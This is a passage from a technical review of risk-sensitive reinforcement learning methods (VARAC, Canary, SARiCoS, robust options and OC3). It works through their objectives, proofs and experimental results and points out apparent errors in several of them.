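*Risk-Sensitive Deep RL* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2020) combines the transformed reward with a multiplier that changes during training. Its variance-constrained actor-critic, VARAC, is for tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. VARAC caps the long-run variance of individual rewards, so it does not limit the variance of an episode's return.

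Each iteration has four parts:

1. One critic learns the values of the rewards and another those of the squared rewards.
2. The multiplier rises if the estimated variance is above the cap and falls if it is below. It has to stay between 0 and a fixed maximum.
3. The policy moves towards actions with a high transformed value, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.
4. The agent sets $y$ to the average reward of the new policy.

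Zhong and colleagues claim to prove that VARAC finds a globally optimal policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations. They ran no experiments, so the proof is the only evidence for the method, and it has several weaknesses.

The error bound assumes that a saddle point exists, which excludes cases like the two-route example. The error is averaged over all iterations and is measured on the Lagrangian rather than the constraint, so a policy can break the cap and still have zero error if its extra reward exactly offsets the penalty. The networks' width must grow at least as fast as the ninth power of $K$, the number of iterations. Halving the error takes four times as many iterations, and therefore a network at least 262,144 times as wide.

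The proof also appears to contain a sign error. Let $\rho_k$ be the average reward of the current policy and $\rho^*$ that of the best one. The policy update uses $y = \rho_k$, but the comparison with the best policy needs $y = \rho^*$. The difference leaves a term $2\psi(\rho^* - \rho_k)^2$. This term has a plus sign in a lemma but a minus sign in the step that applies the lemma, which allows Zhong and colleagues to drop it. With the correct sign, it disappears only when the current policy already earns as much as the best one.

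This is the same difficulty as in the example with rewards of 1 and 10. VARAC would escape that trap, because a variance of 0 is below any cap and the multiplier would fall. But the proof doesn't show that it escapes such traps in general, so global optimality remains unproven.

### From variance to the chance of a bad outcome

A cap on variance is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but a designer usually cares about something more concrete, such as the chance that costs exceed a budget. Cantelli's inequality connects the two. For any random quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any $t > 0$,

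$$\Pr(X \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

Whenever $X - \mu$ is at least $t$, the square $(X - \mu + u)^2$ is at least $(t+u)^2$ for any $u \ge 0$. The probability that $X - \mu$ is at least $t$ is therefore at most the mean of that square divided by $(t+u)^2$, which is $(\sigma^2 + u^2)/(t+u)^2$. Choosing $u = \sigma^2/t$ gives the result.

If the mean cost is three standard deviations below the limit, the chance of reaching the limit is at most $1/(1+9)$, or 10 per cent. At seven standard deviations it is at most 2 per cent. For a normal distribution the chance at three standard deviations is only about 0.1 per cent, but the inequality must hold for every distribution. The worst case at three standard deviations has two outcomes, one exactly at the limit with probability 0.1 and the other slightly below the mean.

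The same bound applies to unusually low returns, so it can help to choose $c$. Suppose returns below 20 should occur in at most 10 per cent of episodes. If the mean return is 45.68, a standard deviation of at most $25.68/3 = 8.56$ guarantees this, which means a variance cap of about 73. A policy with a lower mean would need a tighter cap, so it is better to constrain the mean and variance together.

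Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this in a method they call Canary. The agent receives costs separately from rewards, and its total cost $C$ should exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Inserting the limit into Cantelli's inequality turns this into

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}\;\le\; \ell$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

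To estimate $\sigma$, Canary needs the mean of $C^2$, the square of a sum. Tangri and Calliess split it into steps by keeping a running total. If $K_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $Y_t$ the discounted cost up to that point, then

$$C^2 = \sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma^t K_t^2 + 2\,Y_t K_t\bigr)$$

With costs of 3 and then 4 and no discounting, the first step contributes 9 to the squared total and the second contributes $16 + 24 = 40$. The sum is 49, the square of 7. Each contribution depends on the running total and the current discount, so Canary adds both to the state. Ordinary critics can then learn the squared total like any other discounted sum.

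At each update, Canary searches within a small distance of the current policy for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies the constraint, without using a multiplier. If no nearby policy satisfies it, Canary reduces the violation and ignores the reward. If even the mean cost is above the limit and cannot get below it in one update, Canary reduces the mean first.

Other methods measure the worst episodes directly, by counting those over the limit or constraining the CVaR. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a batch of 100 episodes contains only about two such episodes, so the estimates are very noisy. Estimates of the mean and variance use every episode. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative error of these estimates stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, provided that most episodes have some cost.

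### What Canary achieved

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 30 training runs per task. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent steers around hazards to a target. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Each table cell gives the share of episodes over the cost limit, the share of training runs that met the 2 per cent target, and the reward, all for the second half of training.

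| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |
| CPO, counts violations | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO, limits CVaR | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO, limits CVaR | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |

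Canary has the lowest violation rate in every task. In PointGoal, however, CVaR-CPO met the target equally often, and in two tasks 4 of Canary's 30 runs missed it. Canary also earns much less reward than an unconstrained agent, with 4.0 points compared to 69 in PointGoal.

The reason for Canary's success is less clear than the table suggests. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended without satisfying its Cantelli constraint. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, but the constraint requires 7. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. The actual rates were below 2 per cent because the cost distributions were milder than the worst case, so the agents were safe in these tests without a guarantee of safety.

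The method's bound on violations during training doesn't fill this gap, because it grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

Assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse, because at the same distances it predicts violation rates 2 million times too low in EcoAnt and 30,000 times too low in PointGoal. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper limit on the violation rate, but only if the mean and variance are right. An accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes is absent from about 90 per cent of batches of 100, and the variance estimated from those batches is too low.

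### Carrying these methods over to options

None of these methods mentions options, but an agent with options can use them with few changes. The state-option pair takes the place of the state. Jain and Precup write its transition probabilities as

$$P(s',\omega' \mid s,\omega,a) = P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Bigl[\bigl(1-\beta_\omega(s')\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}_{\omega'=\omega} + \beta_\omega(s')\,\pi_\Omega(\omega'\mid s')\Bigr]$$

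where $\mathbf{1}_{\omega'=\omega}$ is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. If an option stops with probability 0.25 and the agent then picks between two options at random, the same option is running on the next step with probability $0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875$.

These probabilities contain the termination function and the policy over options, both of which change as the agent learns. To obtain an ordinary MDP with fixed transitions, these decisions have to become part of the action. In state $s$, with option $\omega$ carried over from the previous step, the agent chooses an option $\omega'$ and a primitive action $a$ together, with probability

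$$\Bigl[\bigl(1-\beta_\omega(s)\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}_{\omega'=\omega} + \beta_\omega(s)\,\pi_\Omega(\omega'\mid s)\Bigr]\;\pi_{\omega'}(a\mid s)$$

This is a policy like any other, so any policy gradient algorithm can train all its parts at once. The agent can also keep option-critic's own updates, which work for any reward that doesn't depend on the policy. The transformed reward doesn't depend on it when $\psi$ and $y$ are fixed. Neither approach needs the derivative of the squared TD error, which is missing from the 2019 gradients for options.

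The per-step version would fail in the four-rooms grid. With the weight of 0.1 that Jain and Precup used and $y = 0.45$, the transformed reward for reaching the goal is $50 - 250 + 4.5$, or about −196, so the agent would learn to avoid it. Canary's running total solves this problem. Let $Y_t$ now be the discounted reward collected so far, and use

$$\hat R_t = (1 + 2\psi y)\,R_{t+1} - \psi\bigl(\gamma^t R_{t+1}^2 + 2\,Y_t R_{t+1}\bigr)$$

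When $y$ equals the mean return, the discounted sum of these rewards, minus $\psi y^2$, has mean $\mathbb{E}[G] - \psi\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$. The long route then scores 44.77 for any weight $\psi$.

This reward also corrects the error in the earlier example, where the 2019 update moves towards a guaranteed 60 even though a guaranteed 40 scores higher on the objective at $\psi = 0.2$. With $y = 45$, the transformed reward is 440 for the 40 and 420 for the 60, so the agent learns to take the 40. Because one critic learns both the mean and the variance, the agent can no longer combine the mean of one option with the variance of another.

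The change has drawbacks. The running total takes many possible values, so even a small grid needs function approximation instead of a table. The whole agent must share a single $y$, because a separate one for each option would ignore the differences between options. If the multiplier also changes, the agent can cycle between a noisy option and a quiet one, just as it does between the two routes. The change also doesn't stop options from becoming shorter during training.

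These papers also provide no evidence that the approach works in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested only agents without options, as did Tangri and Calliess. Zhong and colleagues tested no agents, and Jain and Precup trained options, but with a fixed penalty weight.

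## Risk-conscious skills: maximising the chance of reaching a target

Canary controls the chance of a bad episode indirectly, through the mean and variance of its costs, but an agent can also directly maximise the chance of a good one. Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) took this approach in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, two years before Safe Option-Critic. They describe their method, SARiCoS, as the first to bring risk sensitivity into hierarchical reinforcement learning. It trains an agent to reach a target return before a deadline by learning which option (or "skill", in their terms) to run and how much risk to take when running it.

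### The probabilistic-goal objective

For a target $b$ and an episode of $T$ steps, the agent maximises

$$\Pr\bigl(R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T \ge b\bigr)$$

An episode counts as 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, regardless of the margin. Mankowitz and colleagues call the problem of maximising the chance of reaching the target with options a probabilistic-goal semi-Markov decision process.

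Xu and Mannor studied this objective for agents without options in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011). One of their examples shows why the agent must keep track of the reward it has collected. The first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. On the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble worth +1 or −2 with equal probability. The target is a total of at least 0. Always playing safe and always gambling each succeed half the time. An agent that plays safe after +1 and gambles after −1 succeeds 75 per cent of the time, although its expected total is −0.25, compared with 0 for always playing safe. A policy that depends only on the state cannot do this, because the second step begins in the same state either way.

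The solution is to add the running total $Y_t$ to the state, as Canary does with costs. The agent then receives a new reward, which is 1 on the last step if $Y_T \ge b$ and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of these rewards is the probability of success, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise it. The objective contains no squared average, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise.

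Xu and Mannor prove that, to maximise its chance of reaching a target, an agent needs to know only the state, the running total of its rewards and the time step. Unlike an agent with a cap on its variance, it doesn't need to choose actions at random. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. If rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and there are $T$ time steps, tracking the running total requires about $2TK$ copies of each state, or 1,500 for $T = 150$ and $K = 5$. In a test on replacing a worn machine, Xu and Mannor computed a separate policy for each cost limit from 5 to 9. In 1,000 simulations per policy, each policy was the best at staying within its own limit.

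Mankowitz and colleagues leave the time step out of the state. The new reward depends on when the episode ends, so the process isn't Markov without the time step. For example, an agent that is half a point short of its target should be patient with 100 steps left and take chances with five left. Their agent can distinguish these situations only indirectly, through its position and running total. In a 2017 rewrite of the paper, they argue that adding time to the state would be computationally inefficient.

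Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show how the objective can fail without a deadline. Suppose an agent wants a discounted return above 0, and at each step it can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting one more step never lowers the chance of success, as long as the agent eventually collects the reward. A method that plans one step at a time can therefore wait at every step and never collect it. With a fixed deadline, planning backwards from the last step avoids this.

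### Learning which option to run and how boldly

SARiCoS starts from a given set of options and doesn't learn their termination functions. Each option has one extra number, the risk-awareness parameter $u$, which might set how hard a player kicks the ball. In the enlarged state $x = (s,Y)$, the agent first draws an option from the policy over options, $\pi_\Omega(\omega \mid x)$, with parameters $\phi$. It then draws $u$ from a distribution $p(u \mid x,\omega)$, with parameters $w$. SARiCoS learns both $\phi$ and $w$.

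The gradient uses the same likelihood-ratio method as Tamar and colleagues' variance gradient. Let $I$ be 1 if the episode reaches the target and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[I\sum_t\frac{\partial\log\pi_\Omega(\omega_t\mid x_t)}{\partial\phi}\Bigr], \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[I\sum_t\frac{\partial\log p(u_t\mid x_t,\omega_t)}{\partial w}\Bigr]$$

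After a successful episode, the agent becomes more likely to repeat all the choices it made. For example, if it usually kicks with a power of 60 but kicks once with 80 and then reaches the target, its average power in similar situations rises. In this basic version, a failed episode changes nothing. An agent that almost never reaches its target therefore learns almost nothing, so the target must be one that its initial behaviour sometimes reaches.

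Mankowitz and colleagues prove that SARiCoS converges to a local optimum under several assumptions. The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The parameters must stay bounded, and the gradients must change smoothly. The proof also assumes that, for any fixed policy over options, the risk parameters have a single equilibrium that attracts them from every starting point, and that the policy over options has one as well. These last two assumptions are very strong because they exclude problems with several stable local optima, although the theorem refers to a set of them.

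The theorem also requires the step size for $w$ to be larger than the step size for $\phi$. The proof depends on a stronger condition, that the ratio of the smaller step size to the larger shrinks to zero. The gap is probably harmless because both updates increase the same objective, so they don't work against each other as the updates to a policy and a Lagrange multiplier do.

### A striker against a goalkeeper

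Mankowitz and colleagues tested SARiCoS in the RoboCup 2D soccer simulator, with one striker against one goalkeeper. The striker had 150 steps and three options: move to the ball, shoot, or dribble towards the goal. It learned when to use each option and how hard to kick while dribbling, from 0 to 150. The target was 1.0. They trained three agents per scenario for 20,000 episodes each, using an actor-critic version of the algorithm to reduce noise.

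The underlying rewards reflected ordinary soccer strategy. The striker received small rewards for moving to the ball, dribbling outside the penalty box and shooting from nearby, and was penalised for dribbling inside the box or shooting from far away. It also received a score reward on every step, positive when its team was ahead and negative otherwise. The team began 0–1 down in one scenario and 1–0 up in the other. A third group of agents maximised the expected return, but only in the losing scenario. The table gives results per 100 test episodes, with average reward and episode length.

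| | Target, losing | Target, winning | Expected return, losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 74.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Goalkeeper captured the ball | 21 | 7.3 | not reported |
| Ran out of time | 1.0 | 90.3 | 47.0 |
| Average reward | 6.3 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| Average length in steps | 70.0 | 142.3 | 107.3 |

When losing, the striker kicked hard near the halfway line, with an average power of about 100, and more gently as it approached the goal. When winning, it dribbled slowly up the field until its total passed 1.0, then stood on the ball until time ran out. Mankowitz and colleagues call this time-wasting and present it as a complex human behaviour that emerges from a risk-sensitive objective.

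The rewards offer a simpler explanation. A winning team gains score reward on every step, so an agent that maximised the expected return might also keep the game going. That depends on the reward for a goal, which the paper doesn't give, and the winning scenario didn't include such an agent. The objective also doesn't explain why the striker stands still once its total is above 1.0, since scoring another goal would presumably keep it above the target just as well.

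The results also omit the share of episodes that reached the target, which the agents were trained to maximise. The average reward was above 1.0, but an average can be high even if many episodes fall short. The published spreads don't show how many did, because they appear to measure differences between the three trained agents. For example, the figure of 1.0 ± 1.7 episodes that ran out of time fits counts of 0, 0 and 3.

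### The claim about badly specified rewards

Mankowitz and colleagues claim that risk-aware skills can compensate for a reward function that the designer got wrong. Their evidence comes from comparing two agents in the losing scenario. The expected-return agent settled on collecting small rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball, and hardly ever scored. Those rewards weren't enough to reach the target while the score reward was negative, so the risk-aware agent had to find a way to score.

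The average rewards in the table contradict this interpretation. The agent that scored goals averaged 6.3 and the expected-return agent averaged −0.3, so scoring already earned far more reward than standing on the ball. The expected-return agent failed to optimise its own objective, and a better learning algorithm might have fixed this with the same rewards.

The rewritten paper, *Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017), makes the more modest claim that the method can escape bad local optima caused by poorly designed rewards. The soccer results are the same, but the parameter that controlled "risk" now controls "vigor". A useful control would have been an agent that received a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and nothing else. In the losing scenario, this reward is nearly the same signal as reaching the target, so the comparison would show whether the benefit comes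 from the probabilistic objective or just from removing the distracting small rewards.

A target offers limited protection when the reward really is wrong. It removes the incentive to exploit an error indefinitely, because reward beyond the target does not improve the objective. But reward gained through the error still counts towards the target. If standing on the ball had given enough reward to bring the total to 1.0, the losing striker would have had no reason to score.

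The 2017 version adds a test in which an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a bottomless pit. The risk-conscious agents' options had an adjustable strength for the move east, which could even reverse its direction. Over 10 training runs of 100,000 episodes each, these agents reached the goal an average of 132 times in testing, compared with 13 for agents trained on expected return. However, the expected-return agents used the original options, without adjustable strength. Because the strength could vary with the agent's position, the extra control might be enough to explain the improvement without any change of objective.

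### When a target rewards variance

Suppose the return is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of reaching the target is

$$\Pr(G \ge b) = \Phi\Bigl(\frac{\mu-b}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most $v$. If the target is below the mean, the fraction is positive and a larger $\sigma$ brings it down towards zero, so the chance of success falls. If the target is above the mean, the fraction is negative and a larger $\sigma$ brings it up towards zero, so the chance rises. The table shows both cases for a mean return of 10.

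| Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 8 | Chance of reaching 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 59.9% | 40.1% |

With a target of exactly 10, the chance is 50 per cent whatever the spread.

When the target is above the mean return, the agent will give up expected return to gain variance. The chance of success stays the same if the mean changes by $(\mu-b)/\sigma$ for each extra point of standard deviation. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a target of 8, this is +1, so the agent accepts more standard deviation only if the mean rises at least as much. With a target of 12 it is −1, so the agent will give up to one point of mean return for an extra point of standard deviation. A fixed penalty weight on the variance does not change sign with the target.

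The preference can also change within an episode, because after each step success depends on whether the remaining reward reaches the remaining target, $b - Y_t$. This is why Xu and Mannor's agent plays safe when it is ahead and gambles when it is behind. The losing striker is a less clear example, because its average reward of 6.3 was well above the target of 1.0. Its bold play may have helped mainly by raising the mean.

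Gambling makes sense when all failures are equally bad. A team losing 0–1 in the last minute risks little by attacking, because a 0–2 defeat is no worse if only the result matters. Xu and Mannor give the example of driving to the airport, where missing the plane by a minute is as bad as missing it by an hour. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe another case, the search for new algorithms, in which a few exceptional results are valuable and poor ones can be discarded.

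The objective is dangerous when some failures are much worse than others. Mankowitz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a self-driving car could accelerate harder when its passenger is late for a meeting. Suppose a careful drive always arrives two minutes late, while a fast one arrives on time in 60 per cent of trips and crashes in 5 per cent. An agent that only maximises the chance of arriving on time would drive fast, because it treats a crash and a two-minute delay as the same failure. Once it can no longer arrive on time, the objective gives it no incentive to avoid a crash.

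This danger remains even when the target is low. Suppose the target is 20 and the agent has two options. The first returns 25 in 95 per cent of episodes and 19 in the rest. The second returns 25 in 96 per cent and −1,000 in the rest. The agent prefers the second because it reaches the target more often, although its mean return is −16 and the first option's is 24.7.

More recent papers still present the objective as a form of safety. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (2023) describes the chance of missing the target as the risk of a bad outcome, which is essential for safety applications. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies the same objective to choosing routes under a time budget and recommends it for autonomous driving and medical treatment. This is reasonable if the target marks the boundary of acceptable outcomes and a policy can meet it almost every time. But even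 the best policy may succeed in only, say, 30 per cent of episodes, and the objective places no limit on how badly the other 70 per cent turn out.

Xu and Mannor also propose a version that maximises the expected return while requiring a minimum chance of reaching the target. In this version, the size of a failure matters again because a very low return reduces the mean. The agent may have to choose at random between policies. If no policy can meet the required probability, the designer has to decide what the agent should do instead.

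## Options trained against uncertain models

The agents described so far trained and acted in the same environment, but robots often train in a simulator whose settings, such as the friction of the floor or the mass of an arm, are only estimates. This model uncertainty is distinct from randomness in the outcomes. In *Learning Robust Options* (2018), Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues trained options against the worst model in a given set. A year later, option-critic with a CVaR constraint (OC3) trained options for a low average loss, with a limit on losses in the worst 10 per cent of outcomes.

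### Planning for the worst model

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. For a robot arm of unknown length, it could contain one distribution for each plausible length. The robust value of a policy is its expected return if the worst distribution in the set applies at every step:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

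This is the worst-case Bellman equation. Applying its right-hand side to two estimates of $V$ shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its former size, so repeated application converges to a single solution.

Suppose an action leads to a cell worth 40 or a cell worth 0. The probability of reaching the better cell is 0.9 in one model and 0.6 in another. The equation uses 0.6, however unlikely the second model is, so the next state is worth 24 on average.

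The minimum applies separately in each state, so the worst case can combine settings that no real robot would have together. Suppose a robot takes ten steps and loses 1 point on each of five steps if friction is high, or on each of the other five if friction is low. A robot on any real floor loses 5 points, but the equation combines high friction on some steps with low friction on others, which gives a loss of 10.

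Mankowitz and colleagues call their algorithm Robust Options Policy Iteration (ROPI). It repeats three steps:

1. The agent collects episodes in the nominal model, which is the designer's best guess.
2. The critic fits robust values to these episodes, using the worst distribution in the set for each update.
3. The actor updates the policy along the robust policy gradient.

The robust gradient looks like the ordinary one, but it uses the state visits and action values from the worst-case model. The derivation treats the options and the choice between them as parts of a single policy, so it needs no separate theorem for termination.

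Mankowitz and colleagues state that the gradient tends to zero if the step sizes tend to zero but have an infinite sum, the policy changes smoothly with its parameters, and the critic satisfies a compatibility condition. The final policy would then be a stationary point, which may not be the best policy against the worst model.

Even that result seems to need a further condition. The robust return is a minimum over models, so it can have a sharp corner where one model replaces another as the worst. Suppose the first move leads to room A in one model and room B in the other, and the policy goes right with the same probability $q$ in both rooms. Going right earns 1 in room A, and going left earns 1 in room B. Apart from discounting, the robust return is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$. Its slope is $+1$ just below that point and $-1$ just above it. The agent can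 therefore approach the best policy without the gradient tending to zero.

The algorithm also departs from the gradient in the theorem. The theorem weights states by how often the agent visits them in the worst-case model, but the algorithm samples episodes from the nominal model. States that the agent reaches only when its pole is longer than expected therefore have no influence on the policy update.

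### CartPole and Acrobot

In this version of CartPole, an episode lasted up to 200 steps, and the pole had to stay within 12 degrees of vertical. Before training, Mankowitz and colleagues drew five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres to form the uncertainty set. The agent trained only with a 0.5-metre pole, but each robust update used the equations of motion to calculate the outcome for all five lengths and took the worst. The method therefore needs a simulator that can run every model in the set.

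The first test used a policy that chose left or right with the same probabilities in every state, which cannot balance any pole. Mankowitz and colleagues then added ASAP, an earlier method that divides the states into regions and learns one option for each. With a single dividing line, the agent had two options, each with fixed action probabilities throughout its region.

Mankowitz and colleagues were surprised to find that ASAP without any robust training balanced poles of every tested length above 0.5 metres, even when they varied the learning parameters. One option always pushed right, the other always pushed left, and each covered about half of the states. A different pole length changes the next state slightly, but that state is usually still in the same region, so the agent pushes in the correct direction. They conclude that coarse features can sometimes provide robustness "for free".

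The choice of test poles may also have helped the agent. A longer pole falls more slowly, which gives the agent more time to correct it, and every test pole was at least as long as the training pole.

Robust training made a difference in the second test, which used neural networks. One DQN had to learn both CartPole and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow must swing up to a given height. The agent trained on an arm with a mass of 1 kilogram, and the uncertainty set contained five masses between 1 and 5 kilograms. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and trained for at most 3,000 episodes. Mankowitz and colleagues then ran 100 test episodes at each pole length and arm mass.

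The plain DQN alternated between partial solutions to the two tasks. A version with a separate final layer for each task solved both at the training settings, but its scores fell as the settings changed, especially in CartPole. Adding the robust TD error let the agent solve both tasks across the tested range.

This result provides little evidence about temporally extended actions, because each "option" was the final layer for one task and ran for the whole episode, with no learned stopping rule and no choice between options. Mankowitz and colleagues don't state how many agents they trained, so luck could explain part of the difference.

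The comparison does not show which part of robust training helped. The robust agent had information about several pole lengths, while the other agent knew only one. An agent that practised with a random length in each episode would have been a useful control, because it would have had that information without planning for the worst case.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Planning for the worst model ignores how likely that model is. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, argue that this makes options too cautious in ordinary conditions when the worst case is very rare. They instead place a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters to express the designer's beliefs about the real environment.

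Their paper uses costs instead of rewards. The loss $C$ is the discounted sum of costs over an episode, so a high value is bad. The value at risk at level $\varepsilon$ is the highest loss that the agent reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \max\{z : \Pr(C \ge z) \ge \varepsilon\}$$

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Suppose the loss is 0 in 80 per cent of episodes, 10 in 15 per cent and 50 in 5 per cent. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the value at risk is 10. The worst tenth of episodes is split evenly between losses of 50 and 10, so the CVaR is 30. If the worst loss were 500, the value at risk would still be 10, but the CVaR would rise to 255.

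Unlike a worst-case criterion, CVaR takes likelihood into account. If an agent loses 100 in 1 per cent of episodes and nothing otherwise, its CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of episodes is a loss of 10, whereas its worst case is a loss of 100. Using CVaR therefore makes the agent less conservative, but it gives this rare disaster only a tenth of the weight.

Hiraoka and colleagues write CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. This is correct when losses vary continuously, but not when many episodes have exactly the same loss. In the example, 20 per cent of episodes have a loss of at least 10, and their average is 20 instead of 30. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the right answer in both cases:

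$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_v\Bigl\{v + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-v)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The auxiliary threshold $v$ is a guess at the value at risk. With $v = 10$, only the losses of 50 exceed the threshold, by 40 each, and the formula gives $10 + 0.05 \times 40/0.1 = 30$. Any other threshold gives a higher number. The OC3 algorithm uses this formula, so the less general definition does not affect it.

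CVaR is also closely related to worst-case planning. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that minimising CVaR is equivalent to minimising the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. In the example, an opponent who can make any outcome up to ten times as likely would do the most harm by raising the probability of losing 50 from 0.05 to 0.5 and giving the remaining probability to a loss of 10. The expected loss is then 30, the same as the CVaR.

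### The constraint as an extra cost

OC3 looks for the policy with the lowest average loss among those that keep the CVaR within a limit $\zeta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le \zeta$$

The parameters $\theta$ cover the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options. Both quantities average over the unknown simulator parameters as well as over chance events within an episode. The average loss is

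$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_p \Pr(p)\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid p]$$

where $p$ is one setting of the parameters. Hiraoka and colleagues take this average, which they call the soft robust loss, from *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018). The limit therefore applies to outcome randomness and model uncertainty together. A robot that slips at random on a floor with known friction falls under the same constraint as one on a floor with unknown friction.

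Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, had already shown how to learn under such a constraint without options. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the problem becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda\Bigl(v + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-v)\bigr] - \zeta\Bigr)$$

The policy and the threshold $v$ change to lower $L$, and the multiplier changes to raise it.

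Like Canary, OC3 keeps track of the accumulated cost in the state. It does so with a number $x$, which starts at $v$ and changes after each cost $c_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

This number, $x$, is the part of the threshold that remains, rescaled to allow for discounting. Suppose $v = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the costs are 4, 6 and 3. Then $x$ falls from 10 to 6.67, then to 0.74, and finally to $-2.51$. Multiplying the last value by $0.9^3$ gives $-1.83$. The total discounted loss is $4 + 5.4 + 2.43 = 11.83$, which exceeds the threshold by the same 1.83.

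If $x$ is negative at the end, the agent incurs an extra penalty of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ for each unit below zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each point of loss above the threshold adds a penalty of ten. For a fixed threshold and multiplier, this is an ordinary problem with an added penalty, and option-critic's gradients apply to the enlarged state. Jain and Precup's variance penalty requires the derivative of a squared TD error, but the OC3 penalty needs no such derivative because it doesn't depend on the value estimates.

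The threshold and multiplier have simple gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \lambda\Bigl(1 - \frac{\Pr(C \ge v)}{\varepsilon}\Bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda} = v + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-v)\bigr] - \zeta$$

If 20 per cent of losses exceed the threshold, the first gradient is $-\lambda$ and the threshold rises. If only 5 per cent do, the gradient is $\lambda/2$ and the threshold falls. The threshold settles near the value at risk, where about 10 per cent of losses exceed it.

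### The algorithm

One round of learning in OC3 has five steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current options, starting each one with $x = v$. For each episode, the simulator can draw its parameters from the distribution.
2. The critic updates its estimates from the batch, including the extra cost at the end of each episode.
3. The actor updates the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options.
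4. The threshold moves towards the value at risk.
5. The multiplier rises if the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls if it is below.

For the second and third steps, Hiraoka and colleagues used PPOC, as Jain and Precup had for continuous control.

The printed gradient for the threshold mistakenly counts the episodes in which $\max(0, C-v)$ is at least zero, which is true of every episode. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold would then rise at every update until it exceeded every loss, and the agent would ignore the worst cases. Chow and Ghavamzadeh give the correct version, which counts only episodes with a loss of at least $v$. In the experiments, OC3 handled the worst cases better than an agent without the constraint, which suggests that the code doesn't contain the mistake.

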